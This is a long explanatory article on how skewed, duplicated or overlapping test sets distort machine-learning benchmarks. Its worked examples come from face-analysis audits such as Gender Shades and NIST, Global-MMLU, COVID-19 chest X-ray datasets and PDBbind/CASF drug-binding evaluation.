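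## Face analysis: groups that are rare in the test set

ImageNet's builders favoured easy pictures, and their sources also overrepresented certain countries. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that about 45% of the images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. It cites a 2017 study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising several things, including bridegrooms, in pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India than in those from North America and Western Europe. A failure of this kind barely lowers overall accuracy if few of the test pictures come from those countries. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in face analysis, where test sets contain few people from some groups.

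### How an average hides a group

A model's average error rate weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the test set. Suppose a model gets 35% of one group wrong and 1% of everyone else. If the group makes up 5% of the test set, the reported error is 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%. In a population where the group makes up 25%, the same model gets 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 1% = 9.5% wrong. The 6.8-point gap is the difference in the group's share (20 points) multiplied by the difference in error rates (34 points). A skewed test set wouldn't distort the average if the model had the same error rate on every group, but the average alone can't show whether it does.

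A group's error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the test set. If the overall error rate is 2.7%, a group that makes up 5% of the test set could have an error rate as high as 54%.

Suresh and Guttag distinguish two problems that often occur together. A model may learn to handle a group badly if the training data has too few examples of it, and developers won't notice if the test data also has too few. Developers commonly split one collection into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in one is rare in the other. Even with random sampling, the model may be less reliable for a small group, because a group that is 5% of the population will be only about 5% of the training set.

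Automatic face detectors are a further source of bias in face datasets. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, point out that most large collections consist of photographs in which a detector had found a face. If the detector tends to miss certain faces, people with those faces will be underrepresented in the test set. Other face software may well be less accurate on the same people, which would produce the correlation between inclusion and difficulty that Meng's identity describes.

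### The *Gender Shades* audit

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing benchmarks. IJB-A, a US government set for face recognition, was meant to be geographically diverse, and its builders had avoided face detectors to limit bias. Adience is a benchmark for gender classification, or labelling faces as male or female. One of the researchers graded each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and they counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

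Because both benchmarks had few darker-skinned women, *Gender Shades* introduced a third, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), built from official portraits of members of parliament. Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden were chosen for their high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error for the error rate among darker-skinned women, assuming that rate is 35%.

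| Benchmark | People | Darker women (%) | Darker men (%) | Lighter women (%) | Lighter men (%) | Darker women (number) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.4 | 22 | ±20 |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 44.6 | 41.6 | about 162 | ±7 |
| PPB | 1,270 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 | about 270 | ±6 |

"Gender Shades" reports tests from April and May 2017 of commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the PPB portraits. The next table shows the error rates in percent. Its last column averages the four group rates, weighted by each group's share of IJB-A.

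| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All of PPB | With IJB-A's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

With IJB-A's mix of people, each system's error would be less than half its error on PPB, even though the systems and portraits are the same. The real IJB-A photographs vary more in pose and lighting, so this does not predict scores on them. As with the re-collected ImageNet, the error rates change a lot but the order of the systems stays the same.

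Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone also understates the error rate for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. This group made up about a fifth of PPB and accounted for at least 61% of each system's errors.

Nearly all the darker-skinned members of parliament were African and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones European, and the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform, so picture quality could have contributed to the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and pose and included both skin groups. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and made no other errors. They conclude that picture quality does not fully explain the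 gap, and suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

Some groups are small even in this balanced benchmark. The South African subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so IBM's 0.0% error rate on them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

### What reweighting repairs

An evaluator who knows a group's share of the target population can correct the average error by weighting the test items, without collecting more data. In the example with error rates of 35% and 1%, each item from the group gets a weight of 25/5 = 5, and each other item gets 75/95 ≈ 0.79. The weighted error is 9.5%, the same as the error rate in the target population.

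The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few items. Suppose the test set has 500 people, 25 of them from the group. The standard error of the group's error rate is √(0.35 × 0.65/25) = 9.5 points. The group has a quarter of the weight in the weighted average, which has a standard error of 2.4 points. A random sample of 500 from the population would have a standard error of 1.3 points, so the reweighted test set is only about as precise as a random sample of 150.

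With fewer items, the method fails. If the test set includes two people from the group, there is a 42% chance that the model gets both right, and the evaluator then reports a group error of zero. The usual formula also gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/2) = 0, even though so small a sample provides little evidence. Even five right answers out of five are consistent with a true error rate of 45%. If the test set includes nobody from the group, there are no results to weight, and the data support only worst-case bounds.

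Reweighting also works only if the group members in the test set resemble those outside it. Giving portraits of 22 public figures five times the weight does not show how accurate a system is on passport photographs or security footage. More photographs of the same 22 people would add little, because results on photographs of one person tend to be similar, as do results on questions about one passage.

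### The vendors' replies and the follow-up audit

IBM accepted the finding. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said that a new model had been trained on half a million images with balanced types, and that the work had not begun in response to the audit. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested all three companies' systems again in August 2018. Each company had released a new version, and error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from two companies outside the first audit did much worse on this group than they did overall. Amazon's system got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with 8.7% of all faces, and the system from Kairos, a smaller firm, got 22.5% wrong, compared with 6.6% overall.

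Amazon disputed the result in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, arguing that the auditors had tested an outdated version, judged face recognition by a test of face analysis, and not reported the confidence level they used. Amazon also ran its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification.

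The point about recognition is correct, because labelling a face as female and matching it to a particular person are different tasks, and an error rate for one is little evidence about the other. But that does not excuse the gender classifier's errors. Any score applies only to the version tested, and Amazon had updated its system in November, after the audit.

Confidence levels matter more for how to read a benchmark. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a US technology policy institute, makes the same complaint, while granting that some systems had been less accurate on darker and female faces. Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and a customer can ignore answers below a chosen level. IBM did this on its own copy of the benchmark, counting only answers with more than 99% confidence, and reported an error of 3.5% for darker women. The follow-up audit, which counted every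 answer, had found 17.0%. Both figures can be correct. But IBM's confidence scores in the first audit were close to 1 for lighter faces and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker women, so a strict cut-off removes darker women from the test more often than any other group, making a rare group rarer. An error rate computed this way needs to be reported with the share of each group that got no answer.

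AWS's own test was large enough to detect a gap like the one in the audit. With 1,000 people in a group, the margin for an error rate of 5% is ±1.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the disagreement, but the new version, the cut-off or the choice of people might. AWS grouped people by ethnicity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin type because skin varies so much within an ethnic category that a sample of "African American" faces may include few of the darkest. AWS did not give error rates by group in its reply, so the question remains open. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, publicly rejected the company's response.

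The follow-up doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to other photographs, because a company could tune its system to portraits like those in PPB. Anyone could rebuild PPB from the published description, as IBM did. Measuring the gain on other photographs would require a separate balanced test set.

### Face recognition in NIST's current tests

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) studied demographic differences in recognition itself. It covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images, a scale that makes small groups less of a problem. A recognition algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match above some threshold. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative misses a match between two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so Amazon's report of zero false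 positives at a 99% threshold means little without the number of false negatives.

In December 2025, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* described the leading algorithms as very accurate, but generally less so for some groups. The differences are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positives are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the oldest and youngest people, with exceptions. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, and some algorithms show little difference between groups.

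An overall error rate can be far from the rate for a particular group. NIST reports results for one algorithm with its threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

NIST also measures how often a search for someone who isn't in a database returns a match anyway. With one algorithm, this happened about 200 times as often to East Asian women as to Eastern European women, and with another, about 19 times as often to West African women as to Eastern European women. With a third, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women. These ratios partly reflect the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A false match is more likely when the database holds more people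 from the same group as the person searched for. Dividing by group size, as NIST does to estimate the rate per comparison, lowers the first ratio to about 60 and raises the second to about 50. NIST warns that the search results don't carry over to databases with a different make-up.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False positive rates differ between groups even in excellent portraits, and one possible reason is that some groups were under-represented in the training data. NIST recommends that operators set the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate.

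Because NIST reports results for each group separately, an uneven mix of people in the searches affects only the margins of error. Its categories are still coarse, with country of birth used as a proxy for ethnicity. Rarity also limits NIST's 2026 test of iris recognition, where Black women make up about 1.9% of the data and NIST leaves out other races because they appear too seldom.

### Global-MMLU: questions tied to one part of the world

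Language model benchmarks also have rare groups, but these are topics rather than people. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from algebra to law. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages, but translating a question about the US constitution into Yoruba doesn't change its topic.

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people review a sample of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, and they marked about 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A set of 100 such questions would therefore have only about 15 on the rest of the world, where more than four fifths of people live. If a model gets 80% of those 15 right, its score has a margin of error of ±20 points. Reweighting them would be as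 fragile as reweighting 22 faces, so an evaluator interested in other regions needs new questions.

Singh and colleagues also found that model rankings on the culture-bound questions differ from those on the full set, and that they shift more than rankings on the culture-neutral questions do. The arithmetic is the same as for faces. Suppose model A correctly answers 84% of the neutral questions and 70% of the culture-bound ones, while model B correctly answers 82% and 78%. If 28% of the questions are culture-bound, B leads by 80.9% to 80.1% on the whole test, even though A leads by two points on the neutral questions. B's overall lead then comes entirely from the culture-bound questions, which mostly test knowledge about the West.

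The changes in rank are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the sample has only about 800 culture-bound questions, so models a point or two apart can swap ranks by chance. Second, culture-bound questions are common in the humanities and social sciences but scarce in mathematics and science, so a model that drops in rank on them may be weaker at history or law in general. Comparing the two kinds of question within a single subject would separate the effect of culture from the effect of subject, but the groups would be even smaller.

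## COVID-19 chest X-rays: public datasets copied into one another

Good results on two datasets are stronger evidence than a good result on one, provided the datasets are different, and in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic they often weren't. Chest X-rays are cheap and almost every hospital can take them, so many research groups trained models to recognise the disease in them. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* (2026) puts the number of papers on the subject at over 1,000. Many of these groups used the same few public image collections. Sometimes they didn't know this, because other people had copied and merged the collections and released them under new names.

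### Where the images came from

A dataset for this task needs X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, but few COVID-19 images were public in early 2020. J. P. Cohen and two colleagues gathered some from journal articles and websites and put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. By late April their collection had 144 frontal X-rays, and it kept growing. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues found references to it in 68% of the 201 peer-reviewed papers they examined for *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (2021).

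Many such images came from the websites of radiology associations, where doctors post cases to teach one another, not to provide a sample of patients. Severe and unusual cases are more likely to be published, and severe ones are also easier for a model to detect. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, cite a Spanish group whose model had an accuracy of 97% on severe cases, 88% on moderate ones and 66% on mild ones. If 70% of COVID-19 patients in a test set were severe cases, 20% moderate and 10% mild, that model's accuracy on them would be 92.1%. In a hospital where 10% were severe, 20% moderate and 70% mild, it would be 73.5%.

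For X-rays without COVID-19, researchers turned to older collections. One was ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from a single hospital at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Another came from Guangzhou in China, and all its patients were between one and five years old. Many researchers found the Guangzhou images on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and did not mention in their papers that the patients were children. In one early study, Narin and colleagues combined 50 images from Cohen's collection with 50 images of healthy patients from the Guangzhou collection and reported an accuracy of 98%. Cohen's patients were mostly adults, so a model that only told adults from children could have scored about as well.

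### How one X-ray ends up in several datasets

A German group released 243 images of 71 patients as a dataset that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call ML Hannover. Cohen's collection includes these images, and a Kaggle user reposted the collection's cases under another name. Other researchers merged Cohen's images with older X-rays and released the result as COVIDx, which many later papers used. The same X-ray can therefore appear in all four datasets, and a user can't tell this from their names.

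This copying can put the same image into both the training and the test data. Some researchers merged the Kaggle copy with Cohen's original. Suppose every image in such a merged set occurs twice, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the files to training. For each test image, there is then about an 80% chance that the other copy is in the training set. A model that has memorised its training images and gets 75% of new images right would score about 95% on the test set (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75%).

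Copying can also spoil a test that looks external. An external test set comes from a source that contributed nothing to the training data. Gomes and colleagues trained a model on Cohen's collection and validated it on ML Hannover, which was already part of that collection. The systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which researchers claimed external validation on a dataset that contained both of their training sets.

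Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from others and redistributed under a new name. The maker of one such dataset combined three datasets without realising that one of them already contained another. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call them "remixes" and point out that remixes can contain other remixes, which makes it hard to find out where an image came from.

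Removing duplicates would not make two such datasets independent. Suppose they share no COVID-19 images but both take their healthy X-rays from Guangzhou. A model that separates adults from children will do well on both, and the second result adds almost no evidence to the first.

### Recognising the source instead of the disease

The children are an extreme case of a more general problem. If all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the others from a second, the source determines the label. A model can then use any difference between the sources as a shortcut, such as contrast, cropping, image compression, or the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. If it correctly identifies the source of 99% of the images, it has an accuracy of 99%, even if it has learned nothing about lungs. In a hospital where the same machine takes every X-ray, such a model would do no better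 than guessing.

More images from the same two sources don't help, because each class still consists of a single cluster. Reweighting can correct for a rare group in a test set, but here there are no COVID-19 images from the second source to reweight. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues know of no method that repairs a model trained on such data.

To test how easy the sources are to recognise, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to identify whether an image came from Cohen's collection, the NIH dataset, the Guangzhou X-rays of children or CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays. They first shrank each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the middle with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. As far as the records allowed, they kept all of Cohen's images from the same doctor on the same side of the training-test split, so that the network could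 not rely on recognising a hospital it had seen in training.

They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For every pair of sources, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. For comparison, they cite an AUC of 0.76 for a well-known model that separated pneumonia from healthy lungs in the NIH images, with the lungs visible. Models can apparently identify the source of an X-ray much more easily than the disease.

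In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the lungs blacked out. They left one of the three older collections out of training and used it for the negative test images. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Collection left out of training | AUC for "COVID-19" with the lungs hidden |
|---|---|
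| NIH | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.62 |
| Guangzhou children | 0.36 to 0.42 |

The results are much lower than before, so leaving a source out weakens the shortcut, but none of them is what a fair test would give. The values below 0.5 probably arose because the network had learned to recognize NIH and CheXpert images and classified anything else as COVID-19. The children's X-rays looked even less like those two collections than the COVID-19 images did.

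The black square also covers some clues to the source, so these figures are a minimum for how well a network can recognise the source. But the experiment shows only that the shortcut was available, and a network that can see the lungs might still rely on them.

### Training in one place and testing in another

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version 2021) studied networks trained on whole X-rays. They built one dataset the way many published studies had, combining 408 images from Cohen's collection with the 112,120 NIH images. Both classes in their second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain. The 1,596 COVID-19 images came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 others came from a single hospital and were mostly taken earlier. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images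 from the same dataset and on images from the other. No patient appeared in both training and test data.

The networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the external one. For those trained on the Spanish images, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, the first networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and the second lost 60%. The Spanish result surprised the researchers, who had expected images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts.

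This drop remained after DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler networks did no better. They relabelled the images because a difference in labelling could have caused the drop. X-rays in journal articles tend to show visible signs of the disease, whereas the original Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs.

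To find out what the networks were using, the researchers edited the X-rays. In one pair of images, they swapped the letters that mark left and right, whose style differed between the sources. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient by about a million. When they moved a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in COVID-19 images, the odds rose about 700-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Cropping out the letters did not improve the external results, probably because many other clues remained.

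Better data helped. The team built a third dataset from positive and negative images taken at the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although it had only about a twentieth as many images as the second, networks trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 before. Their internal scores were not much higher than 0.80. Castiglioni and colleagues, who trained on 500 X-rays they had collected in Lombardy, also reported 0.80 on separate test images. The two results come from different test sets and may agree partly by luck, but both are far below 0.99. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

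### What an external test can show

A large drop on an external test shows that the internal score doesn't carry over to the new images, but it doesn't show why. DeGrave and colleagues needed the relabelling and the edited X-rays to investigate the cause.

A good external score is harder to interpret, because the model may be relying on a shortcut that works at both sites. In both of the first two datasets, the proportion of men was higher among the COVID-19 patients than among the others. The researchers found that their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, even in images from new hospitals. Suppose 60% of the positive patients and 45% of the negative ones are men. A model that recognises only sex then has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.45)/2 = 0.575, and it will have the same AUC in any hospital with these proportions.

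The effect can be far larger. If a model has learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting COVID-19, its score will still be close to perfect on external images of adults with COVID-19 and healthy children, because the test set has the same fault as the training data. An external test can expose a source shortcut only if the new site provides both classes, from similar patients and with the same equipment.

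DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They found that half of that performance disappeared on external images. They didn't measure how much of the rest came from patients' sex or positioning, so their conclusion is partly a judgement.

### What the reviewers found in the literature

Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 on models that detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Screening titles and abstracts left 415, and reading the full texts left 319. After a quality check, they kept 61 for detailed review (62 in the 2021 journal version). The figures below are for the 61.

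In the quality check, the reviewers assessed documentation. Deep learning papers had to satisfy eight items that the reviewers considered essential for repeating the work, all from CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Papers with older methods needed at least 6 of 36 points on a similar scale. Among the deep learning papers that failed, 61% did not adequately explain how their authors chose the final model.

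The reviewers judged the remaining 61 papers with PROBAST, a standard tool for assessing the risk of bias in prediction studies. They rated 54 at high risk in at least one respect and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one. The most common weakness was the choice of patients, which put 45 papers at high risk. Sixteen papers used the Guangzhou children as controls. Forty-seven papers tested their models only internally. Another 13 reported an external test, but one of these used its own training data.

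Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. They were judging the published evidence, and a model in a poorly documented paper may work better than anyone can tell. The reviewers acknowledge that they excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals because they lacked details of the algorithms. They also note that the labels often came from PCR, the standard laboratory test for the virus, and that a model scored against PCR results can't be shown to outperform PCR, a limit that better datasets would not remove.

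Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues audited the datasets instead of the models. They looked for public COVID-19 X-ray datasets with a dataset search engine, which turned up 112, and in the references of papers, which yielded 64. To qualify for analysis, a dataset had to contain real COVID-19 cases, describe its patients and how its makers had collected them, and be neither a case collection nor a remix. Nine qualified. The 201 peer-reviewed papers mostly relied on other data:

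| Kind of dataset | Share of papers using it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Case collections, such as Cohen's | 70% | Cases chosen for teaching |
| Collections without COVID-19 cases | 60% | Patients and equipment differ from those in the COVID-19 images |
| Remixes | about a third | Duplicates and hidden sources |
| Private datasets | 17% | Often a single hospital or regional group |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers combined several kinds. Only one of the nine qualifying datasets appeared in more than two papers, and it had the poorest documentation of the nine. Timing explains part of the low use, since no paper mentioned any of the nine before November 2020. One of the nine was ML Hannover, so even a dataset that passed the audit could overlap with Cohen's collection.

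Other groups reached similar conclusions. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, warned that published results might be too optimistic because the datasets combined sources from before and during the pandemic. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, examined 19 datasets and complained of "careless mixtures of multiple datasets".

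### Duplicates and shared sources in newer medical datasets

*Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* (2025) describes the accuracies of 95% to 100% in early studies as probably wrong, because test samples had got into the training data. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) warns that datasets assembled from other datasets, and datasets whose classes come from different sources, are not unique to COVID-19.

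Copying is common across medical imaging. *Dataset Collections* (2026) covers 1,034 public datasets with 564,885 three-dimensional scans, of which 64,888 have at least one duplicate. Removing the extra copies reduces the total by 7.2%. If the 782 datasets from one large archive are counted as one, 253 datasets remain, and 107 of these belong to a single network linked by shared images. One shared image is enough for a link, so many pairs in the network may overlap very little or not at all. But the overall figure of 7.2% doesn't show how much any particular pair overlaps, so anyone who trains on one of these datasets and tests on another needs to compare the two directly.

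Two studies of brain tumour scans found far more overlap within single collections. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) audited one collection and found that 569 of its 1,600 test images (35.6%) have a near-duplicate in the training data. Removing these and all images of patients who also appear in training left 773 test images. The mix of sources also differs sharply between the classes, so a model may be able to use the source as a shortcut here too.

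*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) attributes the overlap of patients between training and test data to the way people split the data. One widely reused release contains 3,064 image slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If someone randomly assigns 80% of the slices to training, the chance that a test slice from a patient with 13 slices has no other slice from that patient in the training set is 0.2^12, or about four in a billion. In one collection built partly from this release, the researchers could trace 201 test images back to it, and 95.5% of those had another slice from the same patient in the training data. In a second collection the figure was 100%. Most of the other images carry no patient identifiers, so nobody can check them for this overlap in the same way.

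Training and test sets with no patients in common can still share institutions. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines sets of microscope images of tissue, many of them drawn from one large cancer archive. In the WSI-Bench benchmark, the training and test sets share 83.1% of their cases. Another benchmark, WSI-VQA, separates patients correctly, but every test patient came from an institution that also appears in the training data. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can learn these differences. This does less harm than in the COVID-19 datasets if each institution supplies every diagnosis, because a model can then infer little about the answer from the institution. Even so, the test can't measure how well the model would do at a new institution, and neither can another benchmark built from the same archive.

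Some shortcuts can't be found by looking at the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites examples from chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and brain scans, including cues that people can't see. Large private archives avoid some of these problems. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a model trained on 341,355 examinations from 15 US hospitals and clinics, which performed about as well as expert readers on another 20,000 examinations. Outsiders can't easily check this result, because contracts and privacy rules prevent the images from being made public.

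## Drug binding: a test set that resembles the training set

The COVID-19 datasets shared whole images, and a careful search can find such duplicates. Drug discovery has a well-studied example of another kind of overlap, in which no item appears in both the training and test data but many test items closely resemble training items.

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Such a molecule is called a ligand, the place on the protein where it sits is called a pocket, and the two together are called a complex. Binding affinity is the strength of the attachment. One measure of it is the concentration at which the ligand occupies half of the protein molecules, so a lower concentration means tighter binding. Researchers convert this concentration to a logarithmic scale called pK, on which each extra unit means binding ten times as tight. A model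 that predicts pK from the structure of a complex could save a lot of laboratory work.

### PDBbind and CASF

The usual training data is PDBbind, a collection of protein-ligand complexes with measured affinities, whose structures come from the public Protein Data Bank. The 2020 version has 19,443 complexes. The usual test is CASF, whose 2016 version has 285 complexes, covering 57 proteins with five ligands each. According to *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models*, these test complexes are a sample from the better-quality part of PDBbind, chosen to reduce repetition. Reducing repetition within the test set doesn't make its complexes less similar to the rest of PDBbind.

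Developers remove the 285 test complexes from the training data, so no complex is in both sets. But *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* reports that all the test proteins and a third of the test ligands also occur in the training data, in other combinations.

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, measured how close these combinations are. They compared every test complex with every training complex in four ways:

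- The TM score compares the shapes of the two proteins, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It finds relatives that a comparison of amino acid sequences can miss. One test protein shares only 53% of its sequence with a training protein, but their TM score is 0.93 and their pockets are identical.
- The Tanimoto score compares the chemical structures of the two ligands, also from 0 to 1.
- The ligand distance is the typical distance between the two ligands' atoms once the proteins are lined up, in ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimetre).
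- The last number is the difference in pK.

Two complexes count as similar if the TM score is above 0.8, the affinities are within one pK unit, and

Tanimoto score + (1 − ligand distance) > 0.8

Under this rule, two ligands with a Tanimoto score of 0.6 must lie within 0.8 Å of each other, and two identical ligands within 1.2 Å. Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 such pairs, involving 49% of the CASF complexes.

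CleanSplit, a cleaner training set, leaves out every complex from the original training set that was similar to a test complex. It also leaves out those with a nearly identical ligand and a similar affinity to a test complex, whatever the protein. These two rules removed 711 complexes. A further step removed another 1,451 that closely resembled other training complexes, leaving CleanSplit about 12% smaller than the original.

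Because of the condition on affinity, a training complex that looks almost the same as a test complex stays in if it binds much more or less tightly. Graber and colleagues keep such cases on purpose, because a model can learn from small changes that have a large effect on binding. But this means the filter removes the similar complexes whose affinities a model could copy to get the right answer, and leaves those that would lead it to a wrong one. This may explain some of the drop in scores on CleanSplit, and a filter that ignored affinity would give a cleaner measurement.

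### Scores after retraining

Graber and colleagues first tried a method that doesn't model chemistry. For each test complex, it finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their pK values. They compared this method with Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018, and GEMS, their own network. The table gives the root-mean-square error on CASF 2016 in pK units, so lower is better.

| Method | Using PDBbind | Using CleanSplit |
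|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any information about the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

On the original data, the look-up was about as accurate as some published deep learning models. Pafnucy was much more accurate than the look-up, so it was doing more than averaging its neighbours, but most of its advantage depended on the overlap. Its error was 0.47 units lower than the look-up's on the original data and 0.16 units lower on CleanSplit. A typical error of 1.046 units means being wrong by a factor of 11, and an error of 1.484 units means being wrong by a factor of 30.

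The ranking also changed. Pafnucy did better than GEMS on the original data but worse on CleanSplit, where a third network, GenScore, ranked between them with an error of 1.362. The comparison favored GEMS, though, because Graber and colleagues reworked its design after its first version also did much worse on CleanSplit, while they retrained the other two networks as published.

They could not retrain most other models, often because the code was missing or incomplete. The review *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that graphDelta, a model from 2020, came second on CleanSplit, ahead of newer models. This looks like a misreading, since Graber and colleagues retrained only Pafnucy and GenScore and copied the other models' scores from earlier papers. Other evidence does support a general drop in scores. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) had already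 proposed a split that keeps similar complexes apart. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that the correlation between predicted and measured affinity fell by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models on that split.

The smaller training set does not explain the drop. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no similar complex in PDBbind. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on PDBbind and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit, so it did slightly better with less data. The errors on the other 141 complexes, calculated from these figures and the errors for the whole test, were about 0.88 with PDBbind and 1.24 with CleanSplit. All the lost accuracy was therefore on complexes similar to ones in PDBbind. The small gain on the 144 is weaker evidence, because with so few complexes both errors are uncertain by about 0.08.

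### What a model can do without the protein

Affinity depends on both the ligand and the protein, so a model given only the ligand shouldn't be able to predict it well. Researchers test this with an ablation, removing part of the input and retraining the model. On the original data, GEMS without the protein had an error of 1.424, lower than the errors of the look-up, several published models and AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-based program.

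This result shows that a good CASF score is not evidence that a model has learned how ligands and proteins interact. A low error in this test does not prove memorisation, because the model could instead be using a rule that applies to new ligands, such as that larger molecules tend to bind more tightly.

Graber and colleagues take the ablation on CleanSplit, where the error without the protein was 1.572, as a sign that GEMS understands these interactions. The results support a weaker claim, that GEMS relied on the protein only a little more after the filtering. Adding the protein reduced the error by 0.20 on the original data and by 0.26 on CleanSplit. GEMS may also use the protein just to recognise families that tend to bind tightly.

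Overlap can also lead developers to choose the wrong design. Graber and colleagues added features from protein and molecule language models to GEMS. These features improved its CASF score when it was trained on CleanSplit, but not when it was trained on the original data. A developer who had only the original data would have had no reason to keep them.

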